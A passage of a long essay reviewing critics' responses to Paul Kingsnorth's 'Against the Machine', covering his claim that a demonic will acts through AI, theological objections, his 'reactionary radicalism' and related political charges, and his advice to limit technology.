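Kingsnorth and his supporters base their claim that a non-human will acts through AI largely on people's ignorance of how it works. Kingsnorth told UnHerd that nobody really knows how these systems work. According to the description of the Moore interview, the idea "sounds insane" until one learns that the builders don't fully understand their creations. Tyson calls AI a black box and, like the mathematician John Lennox, thinks demonic intelligences could use it to reach into the human world. But many things that people didn't understand, including most diseases until recently, turned out to have ordinary causes. Better evidence would be behaviour that could not have come from the training material, the designers or the users. Sydney's stated wish to be alive doesn't meet that test, because by Kingsnorth's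 own account the machine's mind is made from what people put online, and, as he points out, people have been telling stories about creatures that turn on their makers since at least *Frankenstein*.

Kingsnorth did suggest one test to Sayers, saying that over the next five years either AI would prove to be a bubble or people would enter "very uncharted territory". The result could show whether he was right that AI is important, but not whether it is a spiritual power, because engineers who expect great things from AI and see nothing supernatural in it also predict uncharted territory.

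Some reviewers who seem to support the demonic claim may support only the weaker idea that AI is momentous. City Journal's reviewer complains that Kingsnorth rests his boldest claims on "vibes", but says of the passages on AI that "you can't help but wonder if he's on to something". He means an inhuman intelligence, and doesn't mention a demon. In Mere Orthodoxy, Rhys Laverty says that AI may be a project "as genuinely demonic as any pagan religion", which could mean that a demon is present or only that people are worshipping the wrong thing. East, in Commonweal, leaves out Kingsnorth's "wilder speculations" about demonic chatbots because the book is long. The word "wilder" suggests that he doubts them, but he gives no argument.

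A person can also believe that something vast is emerging through AI and welcome it. Gray contrasts Kingsnorth with James Lovelock, who saw AI as an adaptation by the living Earth that could bring the planet to a new equilibrium. The writer Daniel Pinchbeck says that Kingsnorth and Nick Land, a philosopher who wants technology to accelerate, both think a self-organising entity is using people to make a body for itself. So even if Kingsnorth showed that such an entity exists, he would still have to show that it is evil.

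### Greed, convenience and the lack of a plan

Labaree says that most reviewers politely ignored the book's religion, although the book makes little sense without it. That is unfair to Gray and the Christian reviewers, but the reviews in City Journal and Commonweal did largely ignore the demonic part. Like other critics, Labaree finds "the Machine" too broad to mean anything in purely secular terms. He asks what force could inspire internet shopping, transgender identity, the enclosure of common land and the scientific method alike. Satan would be an answer, because a single mind could want them all. On this reading, the devil holds Kingsnorth's history together, so reviewers who leave out the devil will naturally find it a jumble.

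Labaree does not believe in the devil, though he would like to. When he gets on the subway in the morning and sees every passenger staring at a phone, he feels ashamed, and he envies Kingsnorth a faith that would explain the shame as a perception of evil. But the book left him more of a rationalist than before. He argues that modernity is not a machine, even if it may feel like one, because machines are designed and nobody designed modernity. He thinks life is becoming digital for reasons of "convenience and greed and sheer simian shortsightedness". In his view, companies run by mediocrities are bringing in AI for banal reasons and filling the world with bots, much as people earlier filled the atmosphere with carbon. He is horrified that no one, not even Satan, is really behind the change.

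Labaree slightly overstates the lack of design. Some of the people Kingsnorth quotes are deliberately trying to build a superhuman mind. But Labaree is right about the overall result. Nobody planned a train full of people looking at phones, and the motives he lists are enough to explain it.

A believer could accept all of those motives and still think a demon was involved. In Christian teaching the devil usually works by tempting people with things they already want, so a believer would expect to find greed and laziness. Fairchild, a Latter-day Saint, considers the love of money one of the keys to the present situation and wishes Kingsnorth had examined it more closely. Tyson thinks sin explains human behaviour better than anything else. Neither would be troubled to learn that the heads of AI companies were mediocre, and a devil could have a plan even if none of them did.

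But a believer who answers Labaree this way gives up most of Kingsnorth's evidence. If ordinary greed explains why companies build AI and why people use it, those facts are no longer evidence of a demon. The believer has to rely on scripture, church teaching or some direct sense of evil, and none of these will persuade Labaree. Labaree jokes that one of the devil's oldest tricks is not to show up when people invoke him. A believer can agree, but would then be treating the devil's absence as evidence that he exists, as readily as his presence.

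Fairchild complains instead that Kingsnorth does not act as though the claim were true. If technology really were the Antichrist, he argues, people ought to drive stakes through their phones and burn their computers, but Kingsnorth asks them only to consider some limits. A Christian could reasonably answer that destroying devices would not defeat a spirit, and Fairchild himself quotes St Paul's teaching that the struggle is not against flesh and blood. Still, the complaint shows how unsure Kingsnorth is, because his caution makes more sense if he only suspects a demon than if he is certain of one.

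### Objections from theology

Several Christian reviewers who take evil spirits seriously think that Kingsnorth has far more to say about the Antichrist than about Christ. The Crisis reviewer finds that readers have to infer whether the Machine is bad because it separates people from Christ. He wants liturgy and ordinary Christian practice, and he objects to the book's air of doom because God is "always at work in human affairs". Reyburn wishes the book were more theological, but guesses that Kingsnorth held back for the sake of a mostly secular audience. This may well be the reason, although Kingsnorth was willing to write about the Antichrist for the same audience.

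A second review on The Gospel Coalition's website makes the charge in more detail. The reviewer says that Christ "essentially disappears after the book's first chapter", and that Kingsnorth presents the way back to Eden as human effort, through renunciation and sacrifice, whereas the gospel offers grace. He also accuses Kingsnorth of misreading the Fall. In the book, Adam and Eve eat the fruit before they are mature enough for it, but in Genesis they disobey God. Kingsnorth also writes that work begins only after they leave the garden, though in Genesis God has already given them the garden to tend. The point about work is a good one, because if people had work to do in paradise, making things cannot be wrong in itself. Some of the other criticisms are a Protestant's objections to Eastern Christianity, which gives self-denial a larger place and has long thought of Adam and Eve as immature.

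Hoyt thinks Kingsnorth missed an answer in one of his own sources. Ivan Illich, the Catholic critic of modern institutions whom Kingsnorth cites, called the present the age of the Anti-Christ. Hoyt takes the word literally. He reasons that since Christians believe Christ is the Word made flesh, the Anti-Christ is the separation of word from flesh, and a machine that produces language without a body, a place or a death is exactly that. The idea is attractive because it explains what is un-Christian about AI without needing a hidden demon, but it also seems to condemn too much. Writing separates words from bodies too, which worried Kingsnorth in his earlier book *Savage Gods*, and Christians have always depended on a written scripture.

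Gray, who is not writing as a believer, doubts that Kingsnorth has fully stopped being a pagan. He finds the essays full of cycles in which worlds are destroyed and remade, whereas Christians expect history to end once. Kingsnorth knows the Christian view. He told Douthat that there is "an end point to history", and he cheerfully told Sayers that the coming of the Antichrist is good news for a Christian, since everything is fine after that. Both ideas can be true if civilisations rise and fall many times before history ends. But then the fall of the modern West might be just another turn of the cycle, and Kingsnorth would need some reason to think that this machine, of all the things people have feared, belongs to the last days.

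The reviewer in First Things is the most sympathetic of these critics and raises the problem that Kingsnorth most needs to solve. He too wants deliverance from the "demonic" enchantments of money and technology, but he warns against giving up reason for the sake of enchantment, and his defence of reason applies here as well. People who believe in spirits need judgement more than those who don't, because they have to reject false spirits as well as follow true ones. Kingsnorth has said that his view of AI is a feeling, and his own tradition warns of *prelest*, a failure of spiritual judgement that can afflict anyone who trusts such feelings too readily.

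## The book's politics and its practical advice

Kingsnorth calls his politics reactionary radicalism. In a passage that Bilbro quotes in Mere Orthodoxy, he defines it as the defence of a "moral economy", based on community bonds, local trade and human-scale systems, against the Machine. His examples include the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. According to Charles Haywood (2025), who reviewed the book on his far-right website The Worthy House, Kingsnorth thinks the Luddites wanted to use machinery in ways that strengthened the moral economy and did not object to machinery as such.

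Kingsnorth took the phrase from the American sociologist Craig Calhoun, whose book *The Question of Class Struggle* deals with popular protest in industrialising England. Calhoun's 1983 article *The Radicalism of Tradition* explains the theory behind the phrase. Marx had expected factory workers to make the revolution because they had nothing to lose. Calhoun argued that the most radical workers in early nineteenth-century England and France were usually artisans, and sometimes peasants, who had a good deal to lose, including their crafts, their villages and often some prosperity. Their communities also made rebellion practical, because people find it harder to let others take the risks and still enjoy the gains when the rebels are their relatives and neighbours. These people were conservative in quiet times but became radical when capitalism threatened a way of life that no government could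 preserve with small concessions. Calhoun quotes the journalist William Cobbett, who wrote in 1816: "We want great alteration, but we want nothing new."

The term is awkward for Kingsnorth, because Calhoun's radicals were defending communities that still existed. Kingsnorth thinks Western culture is dead, and the Crisis reviewer quotes a passage in which he calls living cultures impossible in the countries most under the Machine's influence. He therefore has to ask readers to create new communities. Calhoun's theory leaves some room for this, because he judged tradition by everyday practice rather than by age. He counted handloom weavers as traditional although thousands had only recently taken up the trade. A new community could become traditional in the same sense if its members relied on one another daily and ran their own affairs.

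The Zapatistas, the mostly Mayan rebels who rose up in southern Mexico in 1994, come closer to Calhoun's model. Kingsnorth (2022) wrote in UnHerd that theirs might turn out to be the biggest political movement of the century. They had land and villages to defend, unlike most of his Western readers.

### Left, right and nation

Kingsnorth argues that the cultural left and global capitalism both destroy customary ways of living. He compares them to a pincer, in which the left takes apart history, sexual norms and national identity, and corporations then "monetise the fragments". Gray, who quotes the passage in the New Statesman, calls it an uncomfortable truth. *Opposing the machine* (2026), a review in The Ecological Citizen, agrees that progressives and free-marketeers have a "secret alliance". Scharl mentions an example from the book, foreign aid projects that use money to make poor countries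 adopt progressive values. Kingsnorth returned to the image in the title of *Donald and the Pincer*, his essay on Donald Trump's second election victory, which he attributed to many people being sick of the "political-media-cultural establishment".

The comparison fits some cases well, but two parties can help each other without being the same. In Front Porch Republic's *The Word and the Machine*, the political philosopher Adam Smith reads Kingsnorth sympathetically but points out that global capital once used cultural conservatism just as readily. If so, companies sell whatever the culture offers, and capitalism could do without the cultural left.

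Bilbro reports that Kingsnorth is wary of nationalism, although he values people and place and attacks what he calls the Grid, the network through which international capital turns particular places into profitable nodes. Kingsnorth thinks nationalists make scapegoats of immigrants, who "didn't strip the soul out of the nations of the West." He adds that people who build a country around money can hardly complain when others come to earn some. He accuses the left of wanting both open borders and welfare states, and the right of wanting to preserve both the ethnic makeup of nations and the capitalist economy that is changing it.

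### The case that he is a reactionary

Kirby (2026), in *Reactionary radicals, radical reactionaries*, a review for the Degrowth Journal, argues that a return to traditional family and community does too little about the structure of capitalism. He also questions Kingsnorth's dismissal of Marxism by comparing the book with Marx's analysis of estranged labour. Marx argued in 1844 that wage workers control neither what they make nor how they make it, so they experience their own work as an alien power. Kingsnorth's complaint that the Machine makes people "lonely cogs" is similar. But Marx attributed the problem to ownership, and families who pray together and limit their screen time still depend on wages.

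Kirby's point about capitalism is not answered by the reply Kingsnorth can make, that communists built the Machine too, though this is true of the Soviet Union. Scharl has a better reply. She says reactionary radicalism would rejoin home and work, so that people made and used things in the same place. Such a household would depend less on wages, but it would need land. Villagers had rights to the common before enclosure, and nobody in a rented flat can recover such rights by changing their habits. Kirby's objection therefore still holds, and Kingsnorth's own account of enclosure supports it.

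Kirby also finds affinities between reactionary radicalism and right-wing thought. Critics on the left had made similar claims for years. In March 2017 Kingsnorth published a Guardian essay on environmentalism in the age of Trump. The libertarian communist collective Out of the Woods (2017) attacked it in *Lies of the land* as a call for nationalist environmentalism. The collective called his position *völkisch*, after a nineteenth-century German movement that romanticised the nation's ancient identity. Some of the movement's circles later helped fascism to grow. The collective did not call Kingsnorth a fascist, but said he opened the door to white nationalists. When the anarchist journal Return Fire reprinted the collective's essay in the winter of 2024–25, its editors said that some of the accusations had seemed flimsy at first but that Kingsnorth had since moved in the direction the collective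 predicted.

John Halstead, who once considered Kingsnorth his intellectual idol, went further in *Jumping the Gap* (Another End of the World, 2023). He was responding to an essay, written before the book, in which Kingsnorth called the transgender movement part of "modernity's long rebellion against nature". Halstead objects that Kingsnorth pities a father whose child wants hormone treatment but never imagines how the child feels. He accuses Kingsnorth of confusing sex with gender, and of citing a 1,500 per cent rise in Swedish diagnoses of gender dysphoria without considering that the numbers may have started near zero. He also thinks Kingsnorth makes too much of Martine Rothblatt, who is unusual in being both transgender and a prominent transhumanist. Halstead concludes that "nature" has become a code word for a culture in which Kingsnorth feels comfortable, and that this is how a green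 anarchist becomes a "transphobic proto-fascist".

Harper, who reports the charge of fascism in The Atlantic, disputes Halstead's reasons for it. Some of them show that Kingsnorth argued carelessly and paid little attention to transgender people, but calling him a fascist on that basis depends on a guess about what he really means by nature. Kingsnorth also wants people to escape the state's control, whereas fascists wanted an all-powerful state.

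The older and milder claim, that other people could put Kingsnorth's ideas to ugly uses, is harder to dismiss because Haywood has tried to do so. Kingsnorth criticises the "mono-ethnic identitarianism of the far right", and Haywood replies that this is precisely the kind of rootedness Kingsnorth is calling for. Kingsnorth plainly disagrees, but a people is one of his Four Ps, so he needs to explain who can join one. Smith defends him by pointing to *The Wake*, whose hero loses his land to the Normans, turns to violence to restore the old order and becomes evil himself. Kingsnorth clearly understood the danger when he wrote the novel, although Halstead complains that he has changed since.

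The Ecological Citizen reviewer, who agrees with Kingsnorth about transgender activism, notes that medieval Christendom held together partly by excluding Muslims abroad and subordinating Jews and women at home. Kingsnorth had earlier written that premodern women had "more agency and power" than women today, which the reviewer calls daft because premodern women had no legal redress for rape within the family. Scharl reports that Kingsnorth wants everyone, including men, to return to the kitchen. That answers the suspicion that he would confine women there, but sharing the cooking would not give women property rights. Calhoun thought that resistance to outsiders helped enable traditional communities to rebel, so Kingsnorth may find it hard to have the strength of those communities without their exclusions.

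Labaree, in the Cleveland Review of Books, objects to the book's complaints about gender transitions, vaccine passports and wind farms. Kingsnorth says he does not believe in the culture war and will not send his children to fight in it. Yet he compares the response to the pandemic with totalitarian regimes, and he repeatedly calls Rothblatt, who has lived as a woman for decades, "he". Labaree thinks he writes this way because shouting about culture is easier than solving a problem like climate change. Smith thinks the same material is perhaps the most important part of the book because of Kingsnorth's thesis that people fight over culture when they no longer have one. That thesis applies to both sides, but most of the complaints are aimed at one. The reviewer for City Journal, a conservative magazine, found Kingsnorth "especially sharp" on the follies of wokeness, which suggests that Labaree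 was right to see a political slant.

### Objections from the right

Haywood insists that Kingsnorth belongs on the right whether he likes it or not, because he considers whatever serves the Machine left-wing and whatever opposes it right-wing. Haywood also believed that no left-wing publication had paid attention to Kingsnorth's recent writing, although Gray's review had appeared in the New Statesman four weeks earlier. Scharl, in Religion & Liberty Online, explains better why no camp will adopt Kingsnorth. Libertarians will dislike his talk of "money power", progressives his talk of "state power", and he tells conservatives that they have little left to conserve. Kingsnorth dismisses conservatism, in Roger Scruton's words, as "a hesitation within liberalism".

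The Crisis reviewer thinks Kingsnorth hardly knows the conservative tradition. Kingsnorth accuses conservatives of a "love affair with private property and the sovereign individual", and the reviewer answers that none of the major figures, from Edmund Burke to William F. Buckley, even hints at such a thing. The reviewer is right about G. K. Chesterton, who wanted to spread property widely so that families could resist big business. But Buckley defended free markets all his life, so Kingsnorth's accusation fits some conservatives, even if it is too broad.

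The same reviewer complains that Kingsnorth borrows Marx's idea of a guilty class, and cites the conservative writer Russell Kirk, who thought "proletarian avarice" was as corrupting as the greed of the rich. Kirby has the opposite complaint, that Kingsnorth dismisses Marx. Both have a point, because Kingsnorth accepts Marx's description of what the merchants destroyed but rejects Marx's remedy and offers no other remedy for their power.

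The City Journal reviewer thinks Kingsnorth forgets that people want to compete and achieve as well as to belong. The reviewer prefers the courage and civic duty of the Roman citizen to the self-denial of the medieval monk, and asks whether people could make the Machine serve faith and tradition. Haywood doubts that the fall of the West would be good, and argues that every society needs common goals as well as roots. He says that medieval Christians achieved great things for the glory of God, and that advice to be less ambitious would have puzzled them. His own great goal is to settle space. Chartres Cathedral, which he admires, shows that people can build on a grand scale without worshipping comfort, but it is a poor argument for rockets, which require the concentration of money, state power and technology that Kingsnorth calls the Machine.

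Smith makes a more careful case for civilisation. Kingsnorth treats the pyramids as the work of an ancient Machine, but Smith argues that they are also a wonder of the world, and that many great writers could write only because other people fed them. Kingsnorth feels the difficulty, writing, "The West is my home—but the West has also eaten my home." He still ends by comparing the West to a sinking ship and telling readers to let go, whereas Smith thinks some of what the West produced is worth fighting for.

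### What Kingsnorth advises

Kingsnorth recommends technological *askesis*, a Greek word for training that Orthodox Christians use for fasting and other self-discipline. Smith quotes his summary that resistance "consists mainly in the careful drawing of lines", meaning that people decide which technologies to refuse and keep to the decision. Kingsnorth distinguishes "raw" resisters, who live as far outside the Machine as they can, from "cooked" ones, who stay near its centre, look much like everybody else and resist inwardly. He is hardest on smartphones, and he would have people avoid chatbots too. But he accepts that using the Machine's technology against it can do some good, "even though it can also be a trap".

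Kingsnorth takes the words "raw" and "cooked" from *The Art of Not Being Governed* by the political scientist James C. Scott. Chinese officials called barbarians outside their control "raw" and those under it "cooked". Scott argued that many of the hill peoples of Southeast Asia descended from people who had fled there to escape taxes, conscription and forced labour. Kingsnorth admires their mobility and their "loose and shifting identities", which made them hard to rule. The Crisis reviewer replies that this is not much help to families with roots in a particular place. The hill peoples are an odd model for a writer who counts place among the foundations of a healthy culture. Scott also thought his account stopped applying after the Second World War, when roads, telephones and aircraft brought the hills within the reach of governments.

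Kingsnorth tells readers to "raindance on the astroturf", where the artificial grass stands for an artificial culture. He wants them to dance to remember their ancestors, offer prayers to their home and call down the Spirit. The Crisis reviewer finds this effusive. The image makes more sense as an admission of limits, since dancers asking for rain cannot make it fall, and Kingsnorth doubts that anyone can produce a new culture on demand. He asks people to "prepare the seedbed" for one that may grow long after they are dead.

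### A programme for a society or a rule for a person

Many reviewers found this advice thin. In Philosophy Now, Repp called the vision vague, and Cocker thought it amounted to meeting public chaos with private calm. The City Journal reviewer asked which luxuries Kingsnorth would abolish, which goods he would ration and which medical advances he would renounce. The Crisis reviewer asked what the Four Ps mean in practice.

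Some of these questions call for a programme, meaning a set of laws and policies for a whole society, which Kingsnorth does not offer. His advice is closer to a monastic rule, which governs how those who accept it pray, eat and work but does not bind anyone else. Judged as a rule of life, it is fairly definite. The City Journal reviewer himself sums it up as throwing away the television, walking in the woods, loving one's neighbours and using technology only as far as it serves the family.

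The Ecological Citizen reviewer raises a question that is harder to avoid, asking whether Kingsnorth condemns antibiotics and anaesthesia along with the rest of modernity and, if so, when he plans to give them up. A person can refuse a smartphone and accept an anaesthetic, but needs a reason for drawing the line there, and Kingsnorth has no general rule about which limits to respect. Smith answers that drawing any line matters more than where it falls, because people living under the Machine learn that they have no right to refuse whatever relieves suffering or satisfies desire. "Only creatures can draw lines," he writes. In The Atlantic, Harper also defends small personal refusals. These are good answers to anyone who thinks one refusal is pointless unless everybody joins in, but Smith's rule is very easy to keep, since almost everyone refuses some gadget. Smith admits that people can be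 too lax.

Kingsnorth says that the "great genius" of the Machine is to absorb its critics, and he thinks this happened to the green movement. Scharl wonders whether the Machine will absorb reactionary radicalism too. Smith gives the example of people who buy *Against the Machine* on Amazon. Kingsnorth admits that he needs the internet to earn his living and that even writing such books may be a trap. Private refusal is harder to absorb than a movement, because Amazon earns nothing when a reader decides not to buy a smartphone.

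The Crisis reviewer also asks how anyone can live without conforming to something that Kingsnorth calls "a tendency within us". Christians also describe sin as a tendency within us, and their familiar answer is to fast.

Gray objects that withdrawal gives no refuge. Kingsnorth praises the poet Gary Snyder for saying that the most radical thing people can do is to stay at home. Gray replies that many people cannot afford a remote Irish smallholding, and that if the system broke down, people from the cities would plunder such places and warlords would fight over them. He thinks countries cannot withdraw either. Kingsnorth laments the opening of Japan by American warships, but Japan then industrialised so quickly that it defeated the Russian navy at Tsushima in 1905. Tibet chose to stand apart, and China invaded it in 1950 and all but destroyed its civilisation. Two examples cannot prove a general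 rule, but they are a strong argument against one country giving up modern technology while its neighbours keep theirs. They matter much less to a city-dweller who has given up a smartphone, because that person was not seeking safety from invasion.

Labaree asks how people could keep medical science and civic order without the state, which Kingsnorth regards as an instrument of oppression. Kingsnorth could answer that a person who follows his rule can still call an ambulance. But then the rule works only because most people do not follow it very far and keep training surgeons and mending roads. Monks have always relied on outsiders in this way, and few people think worse of them for it. But Kingsnorth hopes that small communities at the margins will one day provide "the basis of a new culture", which would have to provide its own medical care.
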